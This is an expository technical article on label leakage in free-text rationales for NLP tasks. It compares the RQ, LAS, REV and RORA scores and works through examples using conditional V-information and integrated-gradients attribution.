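# Removing answer-revealing words from explanations with gradient attribution and counterfactual rewriting

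## Why an explanation that states its answer defeats the usual test

A free-text rationale gives a reason for an answer in ordinary language. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of textual explanations, distinguishes it from a highlight, which only marks words already in the input. A free-text rationale can also include any outside knowledge the answer needs. One of the review's examples comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. In the first sentence a white race dog is running on a track, and in the second it is running around a yard. The label (the answer that the rationale has to justify) is "contradiction", and the rationale is that people do not usually have a race track in the yard, a fact that highlighting the input could not supply.

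Crowdworkers have written hundreds of thousands of such rationales, and language models now produce them on request, either before an answer, as a chain of reasoning, or after it, as a justification. Nobody can read them all, so researchers want to tell good ones from bad automatically. Early work usually measured word overlap with a human-written reference. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that this measure can favour an explanation for an answer the model never gave. If the human label is A and the model answered B, an explanation supporting A gets the higher overlap score. One answer can also have several good explanations that share few words. Researchers therefore began to test whether explanations are useful.

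### The test with and without the rationale

The idea is that a reason for an answer ought to make the answer easier to reach. To measure this, researchers train one model, the evaluator, to predict the label from the question and the rationale together, and train a second model to predict it from the question alone. They run both on questions held back from training and subtract. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, write the general form as

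$$\text{Perf}[f(Y \mid X, R)] - \text{Perf}[f(Y \mid X)]$$

where X is the question, Y the label, R the rationale, f the evaluator and Perf whatever measure of success one prefers. The larger the gap, the better the rationale is supposed to be.

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) found that human-written rationales raised an evaluator's accuracy by about 8 percentage points on e-SNLI, a large inference dataset, and by about 21 on the first version of CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions. Some researchers ask the evaluator for the correct answer, while others ask for the answer another model gave and call the evaluator a simulator. The published scores LAS, RQ and REV all start by subtracting the evaluator's score without the explanation from its score with it.

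A reason can make an answer easier to reach, but stating the answer does so more effectively.

### One question, four rationales

*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows the problem with a question from StrategyQA, a benchmark of yes/no questions introduced in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021). The steps needed to answer each question are not given in its wording. Geva and colleagues gave each crowdworker a term from Wikipedia and a required answer, and asked for a question and the facts needed to settle it. They also balanced the yes and no answers, so a model that guesses is right only about half the time. The worker's facts, joined together, serve as a human-written rationale.

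The question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and the label is True. Jiang and colleagues used the worker's facts as one rationale and made three more from the question and its answer. The last column of the table gives the result of the plain with/without test for each type of rationale, measured as the average rise in the log-probability that the evaluator gives to the correct label across their StrategyQA test questions.

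| Version | Rationale | Gain in the plain test |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | Chuck Norris is a person. Horses are bigger than people. People can ride horses. | 0.121 |
| Facts plus answer | The same three facts, then "The answer is True." | 0.673 |
| Bare answer | "The answer is True." | 0.673 |
| Question restated as a claim | "Chuck Norris could ride a horse." | 0.505 |

A reader who wants to know why Chuck Norris could ride a horse learns something from the first two versions and nothing from the others. A good measure would score the first two similarly and well above the rest. The plain test scores the human-written facts lowest. The restated question, which Chen and colleagues call a vacuous rationale because it only joins question and answer into a statement, scores four times as high as the facts.

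Jiang and colleagues trained the evaluator separately on each type of rationale. When every training rationale ends in "The answer is True" or "The answer is False", the evaluator needs only the last word, which is always right. To use the human-written facts, a model has to combine Chuck Norris being a person with people being able to ride horses, a step that isn't stated. A modest language model can do this some of the time.

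If the logarithms are natural, as they usually are in training code, complete uncertainty between two labels is 0.693. A gain of 0.673 therefore means that the bare answer removes nearly all the uncertainty, and no rationale could score much higher. This is also why the second version scores exactly the same as the third. Once the evaluator uses the final word, the facts before it add nothing, so the test cannot distinguish a careful explanation that happens to end with its answer from the answer alone.

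When an explanation states its answer, the score becomes unreliable, but the explanation itself is not at fault. Hase and colleagues say that leakage does not make an explanation bad, and the second version in the table is a decent one.

Replacing the trained evaluator with a large language model does not remove the problem. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers after seeing examples and explanations of the classifiers' behaviour. To keep the language model from simply doing the classification itself, the protocol hides the class names behind codes such as Class_0. Poché and colleagues then added a dummy explanation that does nothing except name the class, linking Class_0 to "surgeon", for instance. It beat every other explanation method of its family while telling nothing about how the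 classifier works. (The leak here gives away the code rather than the answer to a particular test item, but the score rises for the same reason.)

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tell their predicting model the original answer in both conditions and ask it to predict the answer to a different question about the same passage. An explanation that merely repeats the original answer should then not help. However, this design needs a second question for every item, and it measures how well an explanation carries over to that question rather than how well it supports the first answer.

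### The forms leakage takes

Label leakage occurs when a rationale states, paraphrases or otherwise signals the label in a way that is not itself a reason for it, as in the last three rows of the table. A leaking token is a word or word piece from which a model can predict the label without any reasoning. Deleting explicit sentences such as "The answer is True" is not enough to remove leakage, because it often takes other forms.

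Paraphrase is the most common complication. One example in Hase and colleagues is a question about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to, with "exhaustion" as the label. The model-written explanation is that someone who runs too hard is likely to be exhausted, so a search for the label's exact wording would miss it. Poché and colleagues similarly point out that blocking their hidden class names would not fully solve the problem, since synonyms and descriptions could also reveal the classes.

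When a question has a yes/no answer, the grammar of an explanation can reveal the label. Jiang and colleagues also ask whether dessert can be made with vegetables. "Dessert cannot be made of vegetables" contains neither "True" nor "False", but the negation gives the answer. Tense and verb form can also reveal it. "He rode a horse" and "he did not ride a horse" differ in the form of the main verb as well as in the word "not".

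Stock phrasing is harder for a human reader to notice. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that template-like explanations were filtered out of e-SNLI, but that the remaining ones still largely follow 28 templates tied to particular labels. For example, "X is another form of Y" goes with entailment, so an evaluator can learn the phrase and ignore X and Y. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith trained a model on the human-written e-SNLI rationales without the sentences they explain, and it picked the right label almost 98% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from real content rather than leakage, because the annotators were told to write explanations that stand on their own. But when accuracy is already that high, the reasoning can raise it very little.

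Finally, in multiple-choice tasks a rationale can leak the answer by elimination. Jiang and colleagues reproduce a human-written rationale for the question of which town is known for disco, where the label is Rio de Janeiro. The rationale states the answer early on, then rejects the other options: New York is famous for Central Park and other sights and not for disco, Germany is a country, and a hotel is not the town in question. Removing the sentence that names Rio as the answer would still reveal the label, because Rio is the only option not rejected. The case is also awkward because "Germany is a country and not a town" is a good reason for rejecting Germany, though the remark about the hotel is hardly more than a rejection.

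### Conditional V-information

The gains in the table are estimates of a quantity with an exact definition, which the rest of the method depends on. It begins with Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their motivating case is a pile of intercepted, encrypted messages. In classical information theory the messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. For anybody else they are noise. Xu and colleagues therefore count only the information that a stated class of models can extract. They call that class the predictive family and write it V. The uncertainty that remains about Y once the models have seen X is the V-entropy:

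$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

Each model f in the family gives some probability to the correct label in each case, and its score is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. The V-entropy is the lowest score any model in the family can reach. It is zero if a model in the family is always right and always certain.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended this to the question of what one input adds when another is already known. They were studying the internal layers of language models, but the formula carries over to rationales directly:

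$$I_V(R \to Y \mid X) = H_V(Y \mid X) - H_V(Y \mid X, R)$$

This is the conditional V-information from the rationale to the label, given the question. Both terms include the question, so the rationale is scored only on the information it adds to the question. To estimate this, one trains two models, one with the rationale and one with an empty placeholder, and compares their average losses. This is the same with/without test, using log-probability instead of accuracy.

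For example, if the question-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 on each of three True/False questions, its uncertainty is 1 bit per question, using base-2 logarithms. With human-written rationales, the other model might give the correct labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. The negative logarithms are 0.32, 0.32 and 1.32, which average 0.66, so the rationales reduce uncertainty by about 0.34 bits per question. If the bare answer replaces each rationale and the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 every time, the remaining uncertainty falls to 0.01 bits per question and the gain rises to 0.99 bits.

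The third question has a negative value, about −0.32, because the rationale moved the model away from the right label. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) makes the general point that the value for a single case can be negative even though the V-information as a whole cannot. Xu and colleagues rule out a negative total by requiring every predictive family to be able to ignore an input, so that extra information never forces a worse prediction. An estimate can still be negative, because it relies on a finite sample and imperfectly trained models.

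Log-probability is a finer measure than accuracy, which would count probabilities of 0.8 and 0.99 as the same success, but it doesn't address leakage. The definition of V-information shows why. V-information rises when a message has already been decrypted, and a rationale that states its answer is like a fully decrypted message. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a mismatch of aims, because existing measures assess how easily a model can use the information in a rationale, and a good explanation need not be easy to use.

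### The quantity to aim at

What one would like to measure is the same gain with the leak taken out. Jiang and colleagues treat the rationale R as the union of a leaking part, R_L, and a remainder that carries the reasons, and set as their target

$$S(R) = I_V(R \setminus R_L \to Y \mid X)$$

that is, how much the rationale without its leaking part tells the models in V about the label, beyond what the question tells them. They call this the informativeness of the rationale. For the second version of the horse example the subtraction is trivial, because the leak is a sentence of its own. Removing it should bring the score back to roughly that of the facts alone.

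In most natural text, the words that reveal the answer can't be cleanly separated from the words that give the reason. "People can ride horses" is the central reason in the horse example, and it shares its verb and object with the claim it supports. Deleting every word that points towards True would therefore delete the reason too. The facts about dessert have the same problem with polarity. The fact that carrot cake is made with carrots counts towards True, and changing "is" to "isn't" would reverse the argument.

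Besides the linguistic difficulty, there is a conceptual one. A complete argument entails its conclusion, so every good rationale reveals its label to a reader who can follow the reasoning. The distinction between a leak and a reason therefore has to depend on how hard the label is to infer. Jiang and colleagues make this distinction by testing what a small, simple model can exploit, assuming that such a model will pick up shortcuts but fail to reason. The later steps of the method all rely on this assumption.

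The definition of V-information offers a way round the problem of cutting. The analyst chooses the predictive family, so the text can stay whole while the family is restricted to models that don't use the leaking part. RORA approximates S(R) in this way. First, a small classifier learns to predict the label from the rationale alone, and integrated gradients, a method that assigns each input token a share of the prediction, identifies the tokens it relies on. A text generator then rewrites the flagged spans once for each possible label, so the same question has one rationale slanted towards True and another towards False, while its correct label stays fixed. Next, an evaluator trains on all these versions under a penalty that pushes it to rely only on what predicts the label equally well in every version, which the rewritten words no longer do. The score is the average log-probability that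 this evaluator gives to the correct label on the original test rationales, minus the average from a model given only the question.

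## Measuring leakage, and correcting for it without editing the text

The first step is to measure how much leakage there is. Researchers usually train a classifier on the rationales without the questions and compare its accuracy with chance. People write rationales to go with a question, so many of them should be hard to classify without it. If the classifier still picks the right label almost every time, most of the rationales probably reveal the label.

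Wiegreffe and colleagues trained T5, a text-to-text language model, on the question alone, the human-written rationale alone, and both together. On CoS-E, the rationale-only model still saw the answer options. The table gives accuracies in percent. The question-only figures are calculated by subtraction, using the gains they report.

| Dataset | Chance | Question only | Rationale only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
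| e-SNLI, three labels | 33 | 91.0 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| CoS-E, first version, three options | 33 | 69.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| CoS-E, later version, five options | 20 | 61.8 | 68.6 | 80.8 |

In all three datasets, the evaluator predicts the label more accurately from the rationale alone than from the question alone. Adding the question to the rationale raises accuracy by only one point on e-SNLI, but by 12 points on the later version of CoS-E.

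These accuracies overstate the share of leaking rationales, because the classifier sometimes guesses right even when a rationale doesn't reveal the label. If a share L of the rationales reveals the label and the classifier guesses at random among n options on the rest, its accuracy is L + (1 − L)/n. An accuracy of 68.6% with five options corresponds to an L of about 61%, and 84.8% with three options to about 77%.

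A larger uncertainty is what the classifier has detected. One CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The rationale is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. This rationale is enough to choose "have fun" without seeing the question, but it also gives the reason for the answer.

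Hase and colleagues count an explanation as leaking if their evaluator can predict the label from it without the question. By that definition, human explanations leak in about 85% of CoS-E cases and 97% of e-SNLI cases. Hase and colleagues try to measure what else an explanation contributes, rather than concluding that these explanations are bad. Their crowdworkers, if anything, preferred leaking explanations, so asking people which explanations they like does not solve the problem. Of the evaluator's results, success from the explanation alone was the best predictor of a high rating. It was associated with an increase of 0.21 points on a five-point scale for CoS-E and 0.27 for e-SNLI.

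Three of the researchers also checked the classifier by doing its task themselves on 600 cases. They could tell the answer from the explanation in 87 of the 214 cases where the classifier had found no leak, and they disagreed with it in only 45 of the 386 cases where it had found one. The classifier thus misses many leaks, perhaps partly because the tuning on CoS-E left it with no training on explanations without questions.

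### The plain difference in accuracy

Once the amount of leakage is known, the simplest score to consider is RQ, short for rationale quality, which Wiegreffe and colleagues use. It is the with/without test in terms of accuracy:

$$\text{RQ} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{1}[y_i \mid x_i, r_i] - \mathbb{1}[y_i \mid x_i]\Big)$$

The symbol 𝟙[y | x, r] is 1 if the evaluator predicts the correct label y from question x and rationale r, and 0 otherwise. For human-written rationales, RQ is the last column of the table minus the question-only column, or 19.1 points on the later version of CoS-E. Rationales score below zero when the evaluator does better without them. On the first version of CoS-E, rationales from a model that produced its answer and rationale together scored −6.2, and those from a model trained to write rationales without seeing an answer scored −12.1.

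RQ removes only what the question already reveals, so a leak still counts in full. How much a leak can raise the score depends on how hard the questions are. On e-SNLI, the question-only model is right 91% of the time, so even a perfect leak can add at most 9 points. A leak can also add little when the simulator is a large language model. Poché and colleagues found that, on several datasets, such simulators scored above 0.7 without seeing any explanation.

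Whether the leak should count depends on the purpose of the score. *FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) sets out requirements for measures of how well a rationale agrees with a model's label. One requirement is that the bare label should score highest, since nothing agrees with a label better than the label itself. On e-SNLI, the bare label gained 9 points with pretrained evaluators and 55 with evaluators trained from scratch, which could do less with the question. Ranking the bare label highest is sensible for checking agreement, but a measure of informativeness needs the reverse. Chan and colleagues concede that the bare label reveals very little about anybody's reasoning.

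### Separating leaking from non-leaking cases

LAS, or leakage-adjusted simulatability, was the first of these scores to make a correction. Hase and colleagues treat leakage as a nuisance variable and compare like with like. Their evaluator predicts the label ŷ that another model gave, and they record for each case whether it can do so from the explanation alone:

$$k_i = \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid r_i]$$

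Cases with k = 1 form the leaking group and cases with k = 0 the non-leaking group. Within each group they average the gain from the explanation, and then they take the plain mean of the two averages, whatever the sizes of the groups:

$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, r_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]\Big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1\right)$$

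One evaluator makes all three predictions. During training, the researchers randomly drop the question or the explanation from some inputs, because otherwise the evaluator relies on the explanation and predicts poorly when given only the question.

The ten cases below are invented. A 1 means that the evaluator predicted the label correctly.

| Case | Explanation alone (k) | Question and explanation | Question alone | Gain |
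|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The eight leaking cases have an average gain of 4/8 = 0.5 and the two non-leaking cases have an average gain of −1/2 = −0.5, so LAS is 0. The plain average over all ten cases is 0.3. Case 10 accounts for much of the difference. If the evaluator had got it right with the explanation, LAS would rise to 0.25, while the plain average would rise only to 0.4.

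Cases like the tenth occur in CoS-E. One question asks when people buy products more, and its label is "economic boom". The human explanation is "being able to use", which is one of the wrong options. The evaluator predicted the right label from the question alone, but a wrong one when also given the explanation. Such cases tend to fall in the non-leaking group, because an explanation belongs there exactly when the evaluator predicts something other than the label from it.

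On the real data, human explanations scored 14.7 points on CoS-E and 4.3 on e-SNLI. The e-SNLI score is not very stable. Two more runs with different random seeds gave 1.7 and 5.3, and using RoBERTa, another language model, as the evaluator gave −1.1. The likely cause is the small size of the non-leaking group. If 85% of the 950 CoS-E development cases leak, half of the score comes from only about 140 questions. For one model's explanations on e-SNLI, the 95% interval extended 8.6 points either side of a score of 2.7.

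When every explanation leaks, n₀ is zero, so computing LAS₀ means dividing by zero and LAS is undefined. Jiang and colleagues ran into this with the horse question's dataset, where LAS was undefined both for the bare answers and for the facts followed by the answer. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) that LAS can also be high for no good reason when all explanations but one leak. If 99 explanations just state the answer and the evaluator gets half of the questions right unaided, LAS₁ is about 0.5. LAS is then about 0.75 if the one remaining explanation helped the evaluator and about −0.25 if it misled the evaluator.

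Even with more data, nothing would remove the leak within the leaking group. An explanation that only states the answer still earns a full point whenever the question was too hard to answer without it, and the averaging only limits the weight of such points to one half. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that LAS and RQ both give high scores to vacuous rationales.

### Comparing with a vacuous rationale

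In REV, Chen and colleagues use the vacuous rationale as the baseline. The evaluator without the rationale gets a vacuous statement, b, in place of the question. If the question is where personal mushrooms can be kept fresh and the label is "refrigerator", b is the statement that personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. A language model writes these statements. Because b already contains the answer, repeating the answer in a rationale should add nothing to the score.

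In terms of conditional V-information, REV conditions on b instead of on the question. For a single case it is

$$\text{REV}(x, y, r) = \log g[r, b](y) - \log g'[b](y)$$

where g reads the rationale together with b, and g′ reads b alone. Both are T5 models that learn to produce the correct label from human-written training data. A positive value means that the rationale adds something in favour of the label, a value near zero that it adds nothing to b, and a negative value that it points elsewhere. The score of a dataset is the average.

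Chen and colleagues tested REV mainly on ECQA, which has more careful human explanations than CoS-E for the same kind of commonsense questions. Human rationales scored 0.794, and those from a model given the correct answer scored 0.781. When models had to find the answer themselves, their rationales scored 0.584 if they answered first and 0.560 if they wrote the rationale first. With natural logarithms, 0.794 means a typical human rationale multiplies the label's probability by about 2.2. Crowdworkers who judged 230 of the questions ranked the four sources in the same order, but LAS and RQ reversed the last two.

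They also tried sentences from a knowledge base that contain the answer but have nothing to do with the question. These averaged 0.26, against 1.14 for the human rationales on the same questions. For a question about how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog, where the answer is "bark", the sentence "Bark is covering" scored −4.37. But the filter can fail. For a question about where to put a car near the house, the sentence "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, almost as much as the human rationale at 0.48.

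Jiang and colleagues have two objections to REV. The first is that b already reveals the label. If g′ can predict the label from b with near certainty, a good rationale has almost no uncertainty left to remove. The problem is limited on ECQA, because neither g nor g′ is given the question, and the statement about mushrooms does not show which of its words is the answer. It is more serious with True/False questions. "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" has no negation, so the label must be True, and on StrategyQA the human facts scored lower than the bare answer.

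The same objection makes some of Chen and colleagues' own results hard to interpret. Human rationales on e-SNLI scored only 0.075, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the dataset's stock phrasing. But their comparison text for e-SNLI starts from a template saying that one sentence implies, contradicts or is not related to the other, which effectively names the label. Either the stock phrasing or the template would produce a score near zero.

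The second objection is that REV rewards a rationale for repeating the question. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, a restated question scored 0.436, while the human rationales they scored with REV got no higher than 0.284 on any dataset. This can happen because an evaluator that has only the mushroom statement must guess which part of it is the label, while an evaluator that also has the question can identify the label as the part the statement adds. Human readers already have the question, so they would gain nothing from seeing it repeated. RORA avoids the problem by giving the question to both of its models.

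### Withholding the explanation at test time

So far the evaluator has always had the explanation when predicting the label, so an explanation could score well by leaking the label. Pruthi and colleagues removed that opportunity. They trained a student model to imitate a teacher model, using examples of the teacher's decisions accompanied by explanations, and then tested the student on new inputs without explanations.

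Their example is a university admissions committee. An applicant can study past applications and their outcomes to predict future decisions, and should predict better if the committee also explained its past decisions. But a note that the university received far too many applications reveals a rejection without helping the applicant predict the next decision.

The student's score is how often it agrees with the teacher on unseen inputs:

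$$A(f_S, f_T) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{1}\{f_S(x) = f_T(x)\}\big]$$

The value of the explanations is this accuracy for a student trained with them minus the accuracy for a student trained without them.

Pruthi and colleagues planted leaks to test whether they raise scores under this design. The teacher classified film reviews as positive or negative, and each explanation highlighted a tenth of the review's words. The planted explanations highlighted the first tenth if the verdict was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. This code would earn a perfect score if the evaluator saw explanations at test time. Here, a student based on the language model BERT and trained on 1,000 reviews agreed with the teacher 91.5% of the time when trained without explanations, but only 82.8% when trained with the planted ones. Training had pushed it to attend to the opening words of each review,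 where it learned little. Highlights from integrated gradients raised agreement to 92.6%.

The results were less clear for an older, weaker type of network that learned to predict the highlights as an additional task. With 4,000 reviews, the planted code raised its agreement from 71.1% to 77.4%, but highlighting words at random raised it to 75.8%, so most of the gain probably came from the additional task itself.

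This design measures whether a body of explanations teaches the rule behind a model's decisions, not how informative any single explanation is. The facts about Chuck Norris and horses answer their question well, but they would teach a student almost nothing about the other questions in StrategyQA. The experiments also used highlighted words, not free text. A trial with 30 human students found no significant difference between explanation methods, and the group with random highlights had the highest average.

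Another way to keep a leaked answer from helping is to ask the predicting model a different question from the one explained, as Hong and Roth do. They compared several kinds of explanation on 1,204 pairs of questions, each about one passage. Reasoning written before the answer raised exact matches by 18 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. Justifications written after the answer, which are closer to the rationales discussed here, raised them by only 3 to 4.5 points.

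Some of the larger gain may still come from another kind of leak. One follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The correct prediction is that the model will decline to answer, and the reasoning given to the predictor already notes that the passage doesn't mention such an office. Hong and Roth also gave the predictor one model's reasoning and had it predict other models' answers. With Llama's reasoning, the gain fell only from 24.0 to 18.2 points, so about three quarters of it came from information about the passage that any model could use.

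Other recent work supports the general approach. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers improved predictions of their behaviour by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found improvements for both human participants and language models, but the size of the improvements depended on how the researchers constructed the altered questions. Anyone using this design therefore has to choose the altered question as carefully as the explanation.

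### When the words themselves have to change

If a rationale-only classifier does no better than chance, leakage is unlikely to distort the plain difference much, and RQ or its log-probability version is enough. When some rationales leak and others don't, LAS₀ and LAS₁ are worth reporting separately, along with the group sizes, because their average doesn't show which group produced the score. REV makes most sense for questions with open answers, where b leaves some doubt about the label. Withholding the explanations at test time is safer for judging an explanation method as a whole.

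The horse rationale that gives the facts and then the answer fits none of these cases. Every rationale of its type leaks, so LAS is undefined. The label is True or False, so a vacuous statement reveals it. The aim is to score this rationale as an explanation of this answer, so testing on other questions is not an option. Deleting the last sentence would be enough here, but not when the revealing words are in the same sentence as the reason. The evaluator then has to stop using those words while keeping the rest of the sentence, which requires identifying them first.

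## Locating the revealing words with integrated gradients

RORA flags the words that its rationale-only classifier depends on. An attribution method scores each token's contribution to a prediction, and tokens with high scores may reveal the answer.

The simplest method is to delete each word in turn and measure how far the predicted probability falls, but this fails when a revealing word is repeated. For example, if a rationale contains the word "True" twice, either occurrence alone raises the label's predicted probability to 98.2%, and both together raise it to 99.97%. Deleting one lowers the probability by less than two points, so neither looks important, even though together they determine the prediction. Gradient methods don't need a separate run for every word, but the simplest ones have much the same weakness.

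### When the gradient is flat

The gradient of a prediction is the rate at which it would change if the input changed by a tiny amount. Multiplying the gradient by the input's value gives a natural first estimate of that input's contribution, and in a purely linear model the estimate is exact. Neural networks are not linear, though, and their outputs often level off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network that has a single input:

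$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. The output therefore rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though it is the network's only input and moving it from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1.

Small gradients on revealing words are very common in leak detection because probabilities level off near 0 and 1. Given "The answer is True", a classifier predicts the answer with probability close to 1, and a slight change to the vector for "True" would barely change that probability. The gradient for "True" is therefore small, and it shrinks further as the leak becomes more blatant.

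### Adding up the gradients on the way

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose instead, starts from a reference input that stands for the absence of information. For text this is usually a sequence of word vectors with every number set to zero. The method moves in a straight line from the reference x′ to the real input x and collects the gradient at every point on the way:

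$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

F is the model's output, such as the probability of a label, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is how far input i moves from its reference value. In the one-input network, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the average is 0.5. The distance is 2, so the input receives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

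In practice a sum over m evenly spaced points replaces the integral:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the true value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a strongly nonlinear translation network. The number of points doesn't depend on the number of words. Jiang and colleagues prefer the method to Shapley values partly because of this. Shapley values divide the credit by averaging over the possible orders of adding the words.

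Each token enters the model as a vector of many numbers, and the formula gives a score to each number. Adding up these scores gives one score for the token. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) does this for a model that writes text by filling in masked positions over several rounds. A positive sum means that the token pushes the model towards the output being explained, and a negative sum means that it pushes the model away from that output. Some researchers instead use the length of the score vector, which is never negative. For example, if a token's vector has two numbers with scores of +0.3 and −0.3, the sum is 0 but the length is 0.42.

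Adding has the advantage of preserving a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The scores add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the reference. This property, called completeness, gives a check on the computation. If the scores do not add up to that difference, the sum has too few points. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap as a fraction of the difference. The check covers only the arithmetic, so the scores can add up perfectly even if the classifier has learned nonsense.

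Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that only their method meets a short list of reasonable requirements. For example, an input that never affects the output should score zero, and two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values should score the same. Later work produced counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) repaired the claim in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* by adding or replacing requirements. The additions include that no input may score below zero if the output can never fall on the way from the reference to the input, and that changing an input's units must not change its score.

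The correction leaves the formula unchanged, but whether integrated gradients is the only sensible method depends on which requirements one accepts. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, one moving from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first input, while Shapley values attribute half to each. The researchers concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

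### A worked example

A bag-of-words classifier ignores word order. It adds up or averages one vector per word and applies a linear layer, so each word i contributes an amount c_i to the logit, the number that the logistic function σ turns into a probability. Suppose such a classifier has no bias term and is given the text "The answer is True. People can ride horses." Suppose also that the contributions towards the label True are 2.4 for "True", 0.3 for "ride", 0.2 for "horses", 0.1 for "answer" and zero for the other words.

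The total S is 3.0, which gives a probability of 0.953. The reference input has a logit of 0 and a probability of 0.5, so the method has 0.453 to share out. At a fraction α of the way along the line, every contribution has reached α times its final size and the logit is αS. For word i this gives

$$\text{IG}_i = \int_0^1 c_i\,\sigma'(\alpha S)\,d\alpha = \frac{c_i}{S}\,\big(\sigma(S) - \sigma(0)\big)$$

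A word that contributes 80% of the logit therefore gets 80% of the change in probability. The table compares this attribution with the gradient at the input multiplied by the input.

| Word | Contribution to the logit | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2.4 | 0.108 | 0.362 |
| ride | 0.3 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| horses | 0.2 | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| answer | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
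| Total | 3.0 | 0.136 | 0.453 |

The last column adds up to 0.453, apart from rounding, as completeness requires. Summing over 20 points would give 0.437, about 3% too little, and summing over 300 points would give 0.452.

Both methods rank the words in the same order here, but the raw gradient gets the size wrong, and the error grows with the leak. If "True" contributed 7.4 instead of 2.4, its integrated gradient would rise from 0.362 to 0.462, while its gradient times input would fall from 0.108 to 0.002. With the raw gradient, a fixed threshold or an average over many rationales would therefore count the most blatant leaks least. Integrated gradients also handles the repeated leak, giving 0.25 to each of two copies of "True" that contribute 4.0 each in a rationale where no other word contributes.

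Without the multiplication, the gradient could not be used to rank words. Every word vector enters the sum in the same way, so the gradient is the same for every word. The editing method MiCE ranks words by the size of the gradient in a larger model, but doing so here would give "True" and "horses" the same score.

For a model this simple, one could also read each word's contribution directly from the weights. Integrated gradients expresses the contributions on a common probability scale, and the same code works for networks in which a word has no fixed contribution.

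### A detector too simple to reason

An attribution method identifies what a classifier relies on, whether or not it is a leak. Jiang and colleagues therefore needed a classifier that would rely mainly on leaks, and they wanted it to be small, lightly trained and not very sensitive to context. They expected such a model to rely on shortcuts, and they cite earlier findings that attributions are more reliable for smaller models. For the True/False questions, they chose FastText, which averages word vectors and applies a linear layer, much like the classifier in the example.

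Without the question, the detector lacks most of what it would need for reasoning. "The answer is True" means the same thing for any question, but "People can ride horses" supports True only if the question is about a person riding a horse. For a different question about horses, it might support False or neither answer.

Light training matters because even a small model can memorise chance correlations. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to predict what kind of answer a question calls for, and its attributions showed that it treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a set of rationales about famous people, a detector trained for too long could similarly learn which names happened to appear with the answer True.

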